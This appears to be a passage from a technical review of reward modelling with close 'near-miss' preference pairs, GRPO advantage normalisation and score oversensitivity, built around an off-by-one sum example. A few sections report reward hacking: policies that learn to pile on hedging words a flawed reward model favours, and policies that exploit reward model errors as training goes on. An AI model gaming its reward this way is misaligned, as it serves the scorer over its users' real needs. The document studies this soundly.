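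PRISM's extra pairs mostly teach a model about the order of steps. A student who does the division mentally would write x = 5 straight away, which isn't an error. An off-by-one mistake is a false step rather than an early one, so lower error rates on PRMBench don't show that PRISM would help with the two sums. The method also scores steps, whereas most reward models score whole answers. Before training, it drops every pair that the model ranks wrongly, on the grounds that such pairs are usually too hard to learn from, but some of them presumably contain the errors that the model needs to learn to notice.

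#### Swapped operators and signs

Other methods create a wrong answer by editing a correct one. Code-Preference-Pairs, one of the datasets used to train *RightDiff*, pairs working programs with copies that have had bugs added. Surface clues, such as comments about the error, were removed.

Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, use edits to help label the steps of a solution. Their label measures how far a step moves a language model towards the correct final answer and away from wrong ones:

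label = rise in log-probability of the correct answer − average rise for the wrong answers.

Suppose a step in adding the integers from 1 to 5 raises the log-probability of the correct total, 15, by 1.2 and that of the off-by-one total, 10, by 0.9. The step's label is the difference between these gains, which is only 0.3 because the step hardly separates the two totals. If the wrong answer were absurd instead, the same step would look much more useful.

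Lee and colleagues normally take wrong answers from the language model itself, and swap an operator or flip a sign only when the model keeps answering correctly. A reward model trained on their labels scored 58.8 on PRMBench, against 38.8 with labels from repeatedly completing each partial solution, and their labelling took about a sixth of the time. Because the edits are only a fallback, it is hard to tell from this gain how much they help.

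#### Traces left by planted errors

Agrawal and colleagues avoid synthetic edits because a model may learn to detect superficial traces of the editing instead of the error. Suppose every planted bug in a training set changed `range(1, n+1)` to `range(1, n)`. A reward model could rank all the pairs correctly by preferring text that contains `+1`. It would score the wrong program higher whenever a user asked for the sum of the integers below n. Matching the two answers in style wouldn't remove this shortcut, because they would still differ by the `+1`.

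Changing the request instead of the answer prevents a reward model from doing well on these comparisons while ignoring the request. In *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) take two answers that differ in which of a request's constraints they meet. If one answer breaks the constraint "fewer than 200 words", they rewrite the constraint as "at least 200 words", so the answer complies. They do this for each answer, creating two pairs in which the chosen and rejected answers are swapped. A reward model that ignored the request would get exactly one of the two pairs right.

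The same method would work on the running example. If the request changes from "1 to n" to "1 to n − 1", the off-by-one sum becomes correct and `range(1, n+1)` becomes the mistake. But Huang and colleagues trained policies rather than reward models, and they note that some constraints can't be reversed. On SysBench, which tests instruction following over several turns, their 8-billion-parameter Llama policy averaged 67.1, compared with 62.5 for the same model trained with DPO on ordinary pairs.

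### Choosing between close and clear pairs

Huang and colleagues also found that policies learned less from close pairs. They made three training sets of 5,000 pairs each, grouped by how many constraints the two answers differed on. The first two result columns come from SysBench, and the last comes from Multi-IF, a similar test.

| Constraints that differ | Constraints met | Answers meeting all constraints | Multi-IF, third turn |
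|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 83.2 | 69.9 | 61.3 |
| 2 | 82.9 | 70.3 | 59.8 |
| 1 | 80.9 | 67.7 | 59.4 |

On SysBench, the loss came almost entirely from pairs with a single difference.

The researchers attribute the result partly to grading errors. GPT-4o-mini decided which constraints each answer met. If it got the direction of one difference in ten wrong, a pair with one difference would have a 10% chance of a wrong label. With three differences, at least two would have to be wrong for the worse answer to appear to meet more constraints, and the chance of that is 2.8%.

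RightDiff, a generative judge, seems to suggest the opposite. For reinforcement learning, its researchers kept only pairs that the partly trained judge got right in two to six of eight attempts. But they had already discarded every pair on which a much larger language model disagreed with the label, so their close pairs probably had cleaner labels than Huang and colleagues' did.

On this account, a correctly labelled close pair teaches a model more than a clear one, but close pairs are more likely to be mislabelled, so the better choice depends on how often the labels are wrong. In *REAL*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) also say that similar answers should help a model draw a precise boundary but that people label them less reliably. In their experiments on conversation data, dissimilar pairs gave better policies. Under their method, people label the least similar answers, so the off-by-one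 pair would be left out.

Label noise may explain part of the disagreement, but the studies also define "close" differently. Huang and colleagues counted differences in quality, while RightDiff's filter measures the judge's uncertainty. The two sums differ widely in quality, but a judge might still rank them correctly in only four of eight attempts, and the pair would then pass RightDiff's filter.

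RightDiff's filter also suits its training algorithm, GRPO, which compares the rewards of several attempts at the same pair. If all eight verdicts are wrong, all eight rewards are zero and the model learns nothing from that pair. The reported ablations vary the reward but not the choice of pairs, so they don't show whether uncertain pairs were better than a random selection. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same filter, but it shares several authors and all its data sources with RightDiff, so its results aren't independent support.

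The filter can also exclude errors that the judge consistently misses. If each attempt is independent, a pair that the judge ranks correctly half the time has a 93% chance of passing. The chance falls to 19% at 10% accuracy and about 1% at 2%. Some of the excluded pairs have wrong labels, but others contain real mistakes that the judge can't yet find. A developer who can run tests doesn't have to give up close pairs to avoid bad labels, because tests are just as reliable when two programs look alike.

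### Preference data from best-of-N sampling

The way developers generate answers also affects which comparisons a reward model sees. In best-of-N preference data, a policy generates N answers to a prompt. The best becomes the chosen answer, and the rejected answer is either the worst or a random one of the others. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) works out what a Bradley-Terry model learns from such pairs.

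Their clearest result is for a simplified version in which the rejected answer is a separate random draw from the policy. With unlimited data, an answer's score becomes the logarithm of a ratio: how often the answer is the best of N, divided by how often the policy writes it. Let F be the share of the policy's answers that are no better than a given answer. If each individual answer is rare, their result simplifies to

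margin ≈ (N − 1) × log(F(better) / F(worse)).

The table gives the margin for two pairs. In both, the better answer is at least as good as 90% of the policy's answers.

| F of the worse answer | N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 1.22 | 6.08 |
| 85% | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.86 |

Raising N widens every margin, but the margin between two answers depends on how many of the policy's answers fall between them, not directly on the size of the quality gap. If few answers fall between a near miss and a correct solution, the margin stays small even when the near miss is useless. For reasoning tasks, Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a policy that is good enough to write decent solutions but often gets them slightly wrong.

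A drawback of a large N is that it narrows the range of comparisons. Suppose a policy writes the correct sum half the time, the off-by-one sum 30% of the time and something unrelated 20% of the time. The next table shows how often a set of N answers produces a pair with the correct sum chosen and the off-by-one sum rejected.

| Rejected answer | N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random one of the others | 30% | 35% | 32% |
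| The worst of the N | 30% | 34% | 3% |

When a developer samples 16 answers to a request, at least one is almost certainly unrelated to it, and that answer ranks as the worst instead of one with a sum that is off by one. A developer who wants the reward model to learn about near misses should therefore avoid sampling many answers and always using the worst as the rejected one. Picking the rejected answer at random keeps near misses in the data.

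In an experiment with prompts from UltraFeedback, 2,048 pairs made with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs made with N = 2. The larger set needed four times as many preference labels but only half as many generated answers, so a large N is useful when labels are expensive. On synthetic data with 131,072 pairs, N = 2 gave accuracy up to 10 points higher than N = 8, but this did not happen on the real prompts.

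The researchers also changed the mix of answers to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and tested reward models on correct answers paired with the highest-scoring wrong ones. Accuracy fell when they added more top-scoring answers, which fits their advice because most answers already scored about as high as the correct ones in the test. Removing some answers with middling scores raised accuracy, but this supports collecting near misses less directly.

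The theory assumes that whoever picks the best answer never makes a mistake and that no two answers are equally good. Neither assumption fits the off-by-one problem. If a reward model that can't detect the missing `+1` picks the best of 16 answers, it will often pick a wrong sum, and a larger N can't correct this. In the UltraFeedback experiment, an existing Skywork reward model supplied both the training preferences and the test labels, so the results show how well a new model learned Skywork's preferences, including any errors in them.

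### Training with ties

A pair labelled as a tie can teach a reward model which small differences to ignore. For example, `range(1, n+1)` and `range(1, n + 1)` differ only in spacing, so their scores should be equal, and a label of 0.5 pulls them together. Using such ties alongside near-miss pairs discourages the model from reacting to every small edit.

Letting labellers declare ties also reduces noise in the labels. In their work on ordinal feedback, Liu and colleagues consider a pair for which 80% of people would prefer the first answer. If labellers must choose a winner, the label is 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.16. If they can also declare a tie, which counts as 0.5, they might choose the first answer 60% of the time and a tie 40% of the time. The average label is still 0.8, but its variance falls to 0.06. In their experiments, reward models were more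 accurate with three levels of preference than with two, and more accurate still with five.

Other methods set the size of each preference level by hand. The Llama 2 team, for example, tried requiring margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for four strengths of preference. *Beyond Binary Preferences* instead learns thresholds that divide reward margins into levels, with "about equal" in the middle. If the middle level runs from −t to t and the margin is d,

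P(tie) = σ(t − d) − σ(−t − d).

With t = 0.5, the probability of a tie is 24% at a margin of 0 and 11% at a margin of 2. In the reported results, the models predicted the strength of a preference to within one level about 85% of the time. This is a loose test on a seven-level scale, because a model that always predicted "about equal" would be within one level for three of the seven.

Tie labels do harm when labellers miss the error. Suppose nine in ten people skim the two sums and call them equal, and the tenth notices the missing `+1`. The average label is then 0.55, so the best-fitting margin is only 0.2. The noise reduction above doesn't help here because it depends on labellers being right on average. This may be one reason the models in *Beyond Binary Preferences* stayed near chance on RM-Bench's code pairs despite their graded labels. A developer can avoid the problem by using ties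 only where a check supports them, such as when two programs give the same output on a thorough set of inputs.

### Judges that reason about the difference

A scalar reward model scores each answer separately, without comparing the two to find where they differ. RightDiff takes both answers as input and first lists their differences. It then writes criteria, compares the answers on each criterion and gives a verdict, all in one continuous text. The last column of the table shows these steps applied to the running example.

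| Step | What the instructions require | Correct sum and off-by-one sum |
|---|---|---|
| Differences | Up to six, with a quotation from each answer, each marked as material or immaterial | One range ends at `n+1` and the other at `n`, which is material |
| Criteria | Two to five testable rules that don't reveal the better answer | The sum includes every integer from 1 to n |
| Evaluation | A winner or a tie on each rule | `range(1, n)` leaves out n, so the first answer wins |
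| Verdict | A decision that weighs the rules by importance | The first answer is better |

Differences in length and formatting don't matter unless the request mentions them. Listing the differences shows the judge where to look, but the judge still has to work out where `range` stops. If it gets that wrong in the third step, it will write a coherent argument for the wrong answer.

#### How RightDiff learns

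A larger language model first wrote examples of all four steps without access to the labels. To write the criteria, it was given the request and the list of differences but not the answers, which made it harder to favour an answer first and then invent criteria to justify it. The researchers discarded examples with a wrong verdict or a false quotation, then trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to imitate 50,000 of the rest.

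Reinforcement learning on another 5,000 pairs followed. For each pair, the reward was

reward = (1 if the verdict is correct, otherwise 0) × (total match score / K),

where K is the number of differences and criteria in the reference example. A separate language model scores how well each of the judge's claims matches a reference item, from 0 to 1. If the reference has four items and the judge's claims match three of them with scores of 1, 0.8 and 0.6, a correct verdict earns 0.6. A wrong verdict earns nothing, however good the analysis. Each claim can match only one item, and claims beyond the first K don't count, so neither vague claims nor long lists pay off.

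The table compares versions of the 8-billion-parameter model. "Unsupported" is the share of correct verdicts that the judge reached without evidence matching the reference.

| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 84.2 | 73.5 | 11.5 |
| Imitation, then reward for the verdict alone | 85.4 | 71.8 | 21.6 |
| Imitation, then full reward | 86.1 | 76.1 | 5.1 |

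Rewarding only correct verdicts improved accuracy on RewardBench but lowered it on RM-Bench, where style often favours the wrong answer. The full reward, which also directly trains the judge to match reference evidence, raised RM-Bench accuracy 4.3 points above the verdict-only reward. Because RM-Bench only checks which answer the judge picks, this gain is better evidence that the full reward helps than the fall in unsupported verdicts, which could simply reflect that training.

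#### Maths and code on RM-Bench

RightDiff's results table also covers other reward models. The scores below average RM-Bench's Easy, Normal and Hard comparisons, and guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Type | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| SteerLM-RM-70B | Scalar | 53.0 | 49.3 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | Scalar | 60.2 | 56.9 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | Scalar | 71.4 | 49.7 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | General-purpose judge | 67.5 | 63.6 |
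| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distilled-7B | Reasoning judge | 83.9 | 56.2 |
| JudgeLRM-Qwen3-8B | Reasoning judge | 86.4 | 65.5 |
| RubricARROW-Qwen3-8B | Judge that writes criteria | 71.0 | 66.6 |
| RightDiff-Qwen3-8B | Judge that lists differences | 75.9 | 63.2 |

In maths, JudgeLRM was 15 points more accurate than InternLM2, the best scalar model in the table. Both were tested on the same labels, so at least 15 points of InternLM2's error can't be due to a low accuracy ceiling. Written reasoning may not explain the whole gain, though. JudgeLRM starts from a newer language model than the scalar models do, and that model may be better at maths. Some of the gain may also come from JudgeLRM being less influenced by style.

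Code improved less. RubricARROW's 66.6% is the highest code score in the table, about 10 points above the best scalar model. Its three-point lead over RightDiff could be chance, since there are only 228 code prompts. Much of the remaining error looks removable too. Land and Bikel's audit implied a ceiling of about 90% on the code pairs with matched styles, so wrong labels probably don't explain it.

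Maths may be easier to judge than code because a judge can solve the problem once and compare its result with each answer's. To reject a program, it has to find an input on which the program fails. For example, one RM-Bench function should round halves away from zero. Python's `round` gives the right result for 14.2 and 14.7 but not for 14.5, so a judge that traces only the first two will miss the error.

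RightDiff's training examples may add to the problem. The larger model wrote the evaluation step under instructions to check each answer against the criterion without working out the correct answer itself. A judge that imitates those examples might describe code without tracing it. The researchers didn't test this, and it can't be the main cause, because judges trained in other ways also scored lower on code than on maths.

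The general-purpose judges that RightDiff outperformed (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B) all date from 2024, and most of the specialised judges have only 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table therefore doesn't show how well a leading 2026 model would do on these code pairs. Mahmud's hardware study suggests that it could do far better, since Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the correct circuit design in both orders 98% of the time.

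### Running the code or checking the proof

To rank two programs by running them, a developer needs an input on which their outputs differ and a way to tell which output is right. The two sums differ for any positive n, but both programs return 0 when n is 0.

The rounding error is harder to expose. Python's `round` sends halves to the nearest even integer, so it is wrong on 14.5 but right on 15.5. If the test inputs are random positive numbers with one decimal place, only one in 20 reveals the error. Twenty such tests would find it 64% of the time, and 100 would find it 99% of the time. A developer who reads the request carefully can find it with a single test of 14.5.

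Software can search for an input on which two programs give different outputs, even when the correct output is unknown. Choosing between those outputs then requires a trusted program, a hand calculation or a judge. Even a weak judge may choose correctly, since deciding whether the integers from 1 to 5 add up to 15 or 10 is easier than finding the mistake in the code. If a long search finds no difference, that is some evidence for a tie.

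Developers can run these checks when they label training pairs or when they score new answers. Checked labels let a scalar reward model learn from accurate comparisons, but the model must still recognise similar errors in programs that nobody has run. Checking each new answer avoids that problem because developers can reject every program that fails and use the reward model only to rank those that pass. However, this requires suitable tests for every prompt and a secure place to run untrusted code.

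Tests can't show which of two working programs is easier to read, and they reveal speed or security problems only if someone tests for them. They can check little about an essay beyond its length.

A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but it can't check whether the statement matches what the user meant. In Lean's mathematics library, for example, `range n` contains the numbers from 0 to n − 1. Someone who wants the sum of the integers from 1 to n could use it by mistake and state that the total is n(n − 1)/2. Lean would accept a proof of that statement because it is true of `range n`, but for n = 5 the formula gives 10 instead of 15.

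## What happens when a policy is trained on close comparisons

During training, a reward model scores several answers that the policy has just written to the same prompt. Because one network wrote them all, they are usually more alike than the two answers in a benchmark pair, and they tend to become even more alike as training continues.

### Samples from one policy

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured this loss of variety with NoveltyBench, which counts how many of a model's answers to an open-ended prompt differ in meaning. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave an average of 5.28 distinct answers per prompt before reinforcement learning on a reward model's scores, and 2.08 after. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the average fell from 2.95 to 2.31. Even before that training, the larger model answered "Amazon" all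 four times it was asked where to shop for a leather wallet. NoveltyBench doesn't measure how small the remaining differences are, and it doesn't test code.

Training also changes which mistakes remain. Suppose, as before, that a policy writes the correct sum half the time, the off-by-one sum 30% of the time and something unrelated 20% of the time. Its reward model is right on 95% of pairs that include an unrelated answer and on 52% of pairs that compare the correct sum with the off-by-one sum. The table shows what happens when training removes most of the unrelated answers. It includes only pairs whose answers differ in quality.

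| Policy | Correct | Off by one | Unrelated | Pairs of correct and off-by-one sums | Reward model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 30% | 20% | 48% | 74% |
| After training | 61% | 37% | 2% | 92% | 55% |

The reward model is the same in both rows. Its accuracy falls because the policy has stopped making the mistakes that the reward model could detect.

Real reward models also tend to do worse on a policy's own answers. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one on pairs from UltraFeedback, whose answers came from other models. It ranked 76.2% of UltraFeedback pairs correctly but only 58.7% of pairs written by the policy they planned to train. Unfamiliar text explains part of the difference, since a reward model trained only on the policy's own pairs did slightly better on the policy's pairs (66.0%) than on UltraFeedback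 (63.0%). But that model still misranked about a third of the policy's pairs.

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues from theory that a reward model's errors matter most among a policy's best answers. RLHF usually maximises the reward model's score minus a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the starting policy. At the optimum, training multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to exp(score / β). If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, the highest-scoring tenth of the starting policy's answers makes up 63% of the trained policy's output. The lowest-scoring tenth makes up less than 0.01%, so the reward model could reverse the order of answers within that tenth with almost no effect.

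With a β of 0.02, ranking the top tenth of answers backwards lowers the trained policy's average answer from the 98th percentile of the starting policy's answers to the 92nd. Whether this matters depends on the task, because answers at the two percentiles could both be good essays, or one could be a working program and the other a broken one.

### How normalisation magnifies a small margin

GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that several of the judges above were trained with, is also a common way to train policies. The policy writes a group of answers to each prompt, and each answer receives an advantage:

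advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. If a group consists of the two Schrödinger's cat sentences, which scored 4.48 and 4.47, the mean is 4.475 and the population standard deviation is 0.005, so the advantages are +1 and −1. Scores of 3.1 for the correct sum and 1.1 for the hello-world answer would give the same advantages. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) points out that dividing by the standard deviation of two scores leaves only the sign of their difference. The policy therefore moves as far when the reward model ranks the cat sentences by chance as when it ranks them with certainty.

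In a larger group, the effect of a small margin depends on the other answers. The next table uses invented scores for four answers. One is correct, two are near misses, and the fourth is either an obvious failure or another near miss.

| Scores | Advantages | Gap between the correct answer and a near miss |
|---|---|---|
| 4.48, 4.47, 4.47, 1.10 | 0.582, 0.575, 0.575, −1.732 | 0.007 |
| 4.48, 4.47, 4.47, 4.47 | 1.732, −0.577, −0.577, −0.577 | 2.309 |

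The margin of 0.01 hardly affects training when the group contains an obvious failure, but it counts for about 340 times as much and determines the whole update when the group doesn't. So a reward model's weakness on near misses can stay hidden early in training and become important once the policy stops making obvious mistakes.

Li and colleagues explain the problem in terms of signal and noise. Suppose a reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. If true quality within a group of answers has a standard deviation of 1, about 99% of the variance in the scores reflects quality. If the answers are more alike, and true quality has a standard deviation of 0.05, only 20% of the variance does. GRPO scales both groups to the same total variance, so the second group affects the policy as much as the first.

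Noise can also reverse the sign of an advantage, and *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that this happens more often to answers near the group mean. In a group of eight with independent Gaussian errors of the same size, an answer whose true score is 0.05 above the mean has about a 30% chance of a negative advantage, compared with less than 2% for an answer 0.2 above the mean.

One remedy is to subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. The cat sentences then have advantages of +0.005 and −0.005, so they barely affect the policy. When Li and colleagues dropped the division, their policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instruction following, rose from 48.7% to 52.6%. On creative writing prompts it rose from 61.1% to 68.1%, though those two error ranges overlap. Dropping the division made little difference in maths, where an automatic check gave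 each answer a reward of either 0 or 1.

The division isn't always harmful. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a study of recommendation systems, bases an item's reward on the share of people who named it. GRPO's division can give an item named by one person in 40 the same advantage as an item named by all 40. The paper calls this a worst case, and the division improved results in its experiments with a 2-billion-parameter model.

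### Different scores for equally good answers

Many groups will contain several answers that are equally good. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, call a reward model oversensitive if it gives such answers different scores. They measure two probabilities:

discriminative ability = P(the better answer scores higher, if the answers differ in quality),

specificity = P(the scores are equal, if the answers are equally good).

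Oversensitivity is 1 minus specificity. Benchmarks that always label one answer as better measure only discriminative ability.

A reward model can have perfect discriminative ability and still be highly oversensitive. To prove this, Viswanathan and colleagues treat quality as a whole number and write

score = s × quality + d + noise,

where s and d are constants for a given prompt and the noise is always smaller than s/2 in either direction. Two answers of different quality are at least s apart before noise, and the noise can't close a gap that large, so the better answer always scores higher. But nothing makes equally good answers score the same. With s = 1 and d = 0, two correct sums of quality 1 could score 1.4 and 0.6, while an off-by-one sum of quality 0 scores 0.3. The reward model ranks every unequal pair correctly. If a group contains only the two correct sums, though, GRPO gives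 one an advantage of +1 and the other −1.

Treating small gaps as ties helps only partly. If the noise is spread evenly over its range and the tolerance is a fraction ε of s, two equally good answers still count as different with probability (1 − ε)², which is 81% at ε = 0.1 and 25% at ε = 0.5. A wider tolerance also turns some real differences into ties. At ε = 0.5, the model separates only 87.5% of pairs one level apart in quality.

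This noise doesn't average out over training, because it depends on the text. If longer variable names happen to raise the score, they do so every time, and the policy can learn to use them.

One prompt in the paper is a request to name a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. Skywork's 2024 reward model scored Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, at −1.3. It scored Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, at −19.3, below the −18.8 it gave Jack Sock, a wrong answer.

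#### Grouping scores

As a remedy, the researchers replace the scores with a few whole-number levels, without retraining the reward model. They score each answer four times with dropout, which switches off a random 2% of the network's units, and use the variation between runs to estimate each score's uncertainty. They then group answers so that any two in a group are likely enough to have true scores within a distance Δ of each other. Each answer's new score is its group's number, counting up from the lowest-scoring group. If all the answers fall into one group, their advantages are zero and the policy doesn't change.

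The researchers tested this on the Ties subset of RewardBench 2, counting two scores as equal if they differed by at most 10% of the spread for that prompt. Each cell gives the result before and after grouping. The last column is the share of prompts on which every correct answer outscored every incorrect one.

| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity | All correct answers above all incorrect ones |
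|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork (2024) | 99.2 → 97.4 | 42.4 → 52.5 | 99.0 → 74.5 |
| Skywork-V2 (2025) | 98.1 → 96.0 | 45.2 → 50.4 | 88.2 → 67.7 |
| GRM | 97.0 → 82.6 | 41.4 → 78.5 | 83.3 → 35.3 |
| ArmoRM | 93.3 → 85.4 | 35.4 → 56.0 | 68.6 → 36.3 |

The steep drops in the last column show the harm. A prompt fails if even one correct answer shares a group with an incorrect one.

Near misses are especially likely to share a group with correct answers. With Δ set to 10 points for the Skywork models, a margin of 0.01 would almost certainly become a tie. Grouping helps if the reward model was guessing, because the policy no longer learns from random preferences, but the policy also doesn't learn to avoid the off-by-one error. If the reward model was reliably right by a small margin, grouping discards useful information.

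#### Effects on the trained policy

Viswanathan and colleagues first built a reward model with a known flaw. In 80% of its training pairs, the chosen answer followed the instructions and the rejected one didn't. In the other 20%, both answers were equally correct and the chosen one used more hedging words, such as "possibly". A policy trained on the raw scores followed instructions better at first, but then it hedged more and more and its accuracy fell. By step 112, its answer to a riddle was full of "possibly". A policy trained on grouped scores hedged less and continued to follow instructions.

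They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on the scores of the four reward models in the table, at two penalty strengths, and tested it on three benchmarks. Grouping improved the result by more than one standard deviation in 10 of the 24 comparisons, and the researchers count the other 14 as ties. One of these ties is a drop in maths from 51.6% to 33.4%, with a standard deviation of 28.3 over three runs. One failed run caused the drop, and the same kind of failure also affected training on raw scores.

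In some cases where grouped scores did better than raw scores, training still made the policy worse. With the weaker penalty, training on GRM's raw scores lowered the policy's maths accuracy from 47.2% to 39.5%, while training on grouped scores lowered it to 45.9%. All these experiments used one policy and one training algorithm, so the results may not carry over to others.

### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

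Razin and colleagues found a problem that seems to call for the opposite remedy. A reward model can rank every pair correctly but give all of a policy's likely answers nearly the same score. They call the variance of the scores over a policy's answers to a prompt the reward variance. If it is low, the policy's gradient is small, and they prove that the time needed to improve the policy by a given amount grows at least in proportion to

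(average reward variance)^(−1/3).

Shrinking every margin to a tenth of its size cuts the variance to a hundredth and makes this minimum time 4.6 times longer.

To test this, the researchers used ArmoRM's scores as the true reward and trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with RLOO. This algorithm compares each answer's score with the average of the others in its group and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. One reward model was a flattened version of ArmoRM that kept every ranking but had a reward variance of 0.111. The other five were trained on preference pairs, had variances between 0.314 and 0.630, and ranked 59% to 66% of the policy's own pairs correctly. The true reward rose significantly more slowly with the perfectly accurate flattened model than with less accurate ones. For the first couple of epochs, one of those five reward models worked better than ArmoRM's own scores.

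The less accurate models' advantage was temporary. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner with these models and could fall as the policy exploited their errors. Higher variance didn't guarantee a better policy. In another experiment, RM-Gemma-2B, an inaccurate reward model, had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own scores, but not in the true reward.

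*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) had earlier reported a similar pattern without this explanation. In its question-answering task, moderately accurate reward models trained better language models than highly accurate ones did.

#### Useful and harmful variance

Viswanathan and colleagues argue that the source of the variance matters more than its size. The policy learns something useful from variance between good and bad answers, but it learns irrelevant preferences from variance between equally good ones. The table illustrates this with three invented reward models that each score two correct sums and two that are off by one.

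| Reward model | Correct sums | Off-by-one sums | Variance | Share of variance due to correctness | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate but flat | 4.48, 4.48 | 4.47, 4.47 | 0.000025 | 100% | 100% |
| Oversensitive | 6, 2 | 5, 1 | 4.25 | 6% | 75% |
| Accurate with wide margins | 5, 5 | 1, 1 | 4 | 100% | 100% |

If advantages are not divided by the standard deviation, training with the flat model hardly changes the policy. If they are, the flat model and the one with wide margins both give the correct sums advantages of +1 and the off-by-one sums −1, so the policy learns equally fast from either. The oversensitive model gives the correct sums advantages of 1.21 and −0.73 and the off-by-one sums 0.73 and −1.21, so training with it makes one wrong sum more likely and one correct sum less likely.

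The two findings are therefore compatible. Normalisation can fix slow learning if the small margins are trustworthy, but if they aren't, it amplifies errors and grouping the scores is safer. A developer needs to know how often the reward model is right when its margin is small, which average accuracy over easy and close pairs doesn't show.

### Reasoning judges in training

A judge that is more accurate on fixed pairs doesn't always produce a better policy. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared generative judges that reason in writing with judges that give only a verdict. The judges had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and compared short stories. A 32-billion-parameter judge, trained on votes from Reddit, supplied the smaller judges' training labels and later rated the policies.

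The policies were trained with online DPO. At each step, the policy wrote two stories for a prompt and the judge compared them in both orders. Pairs with contradictory verdicts were dropped. Online DPO ignores the strength of a verdict, so a narrow preference counts as much as a clear one. Dropping contradictory verdicts removes some of the guesses, but a judge that chose at random would still give consistent verdicts on half the pairs.

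Reasoning judges were more accurate at every size on fixed pairs of human-written stories, but policies trained with answer-only judges reached a higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings. Their lead averaged 126 Elo points across all eight settings, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about two comparisons in three. The 95% interval for the lead was entirely above zero in five settings. By the end of training, policies trained with reasoning judges had fallen an average of 130 points from their peak, compared with 60 for those trained with answer-only judges.

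A similar reversal occurred during the training of one reasoning judge. Its accuracy rose from 79.2% after 250 steps to 82.3% after 300, but the policy trained with the 250-step version was better.

#### Limits of the comparison

The study doesn't show that written reasoning makes a judge worse for training policies. The answer-only judges learned by imitating correct verdicts, while the reasoning judges learned by reinforcement learning, so either the reasoning or the training method could explain the result. The judge that rated the policies was also an answer-only model from the Qwen3 family, and may have shared the answer-only judges' preferences. Another Qwen3 model compared 80 pairs of stories from two of the settings and chose the one from the policy trained with an answer-only judge in 42, too close to half to show which policy was better.

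A policy could also write repetitively and still get high ratings. In one setting, 94% of the stories written by the policy trained with the answer-only judge opened with the same line when that policy was at its peak. A human reader might have rated it much lower.

All the trained judges worked on creative writing, where no test can establish which story is better. A reasoning judge that traces a loop correctly could have an advantage on code that it lacks on stories, but the study's results don't settle whether it does.

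### What accuracy on close pairs predicts

The reward model's accuracy on the policy's own close pairs best predicts the direction of training. Suppose GRPO uses two answers per prompt, one correct and one a near miss, and the reward model ranks a fraction *a* of these pairs correctly. Averaged over prompts, the push towards correct answers is 2*a* − 1 times as strong as with a perfect reward model.

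| Accuracy on close pairs | Average push towards correct answers |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100% |
| 75% | 50% |
| 52% | 4% |
| 31% | −38% |

The accuracy in the last row is roughly that of Skywork's 2024 reward model on RM-Bench code pairs in which the wrong program had the more elaborate style. If a policy often wrote such pairs, training would push it toward the wrong programs.

The average can hide harm on individual prompts. A scalar reward model gives the same two answers the same scores every time, so at 52% accuracy it consistently trains the policy toward the correct answer on about half the prompts and toward the near miss on the rest.

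Accuracy matters most in best-of-N sampling, for which Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal. In reinforcement learning, accuracy on close pairs doesn't predict how fast the policy will improve, because that also depends on the margins and on whether the algorithm rescales them. It also doesn't measure how the reward model scores equally good answers. Accuracy measured before training may not hold later, because the policy's answers change.

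For code, a developer can check the reward model during training by sampling new answers from the current policy and running tests on them. Pairs with one passing and one failing program show how often the reward model scores the passing program higher. The spread of scores among passing programs shows how strongly it separates equally correct answers, although some of that spread may reflect real differences in speed or readability.

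More preference data helps, but slowly. In the theory behind *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the distance a policy can usefully move from its starting point grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each tenfold increase in data adds the same amount to that distance.
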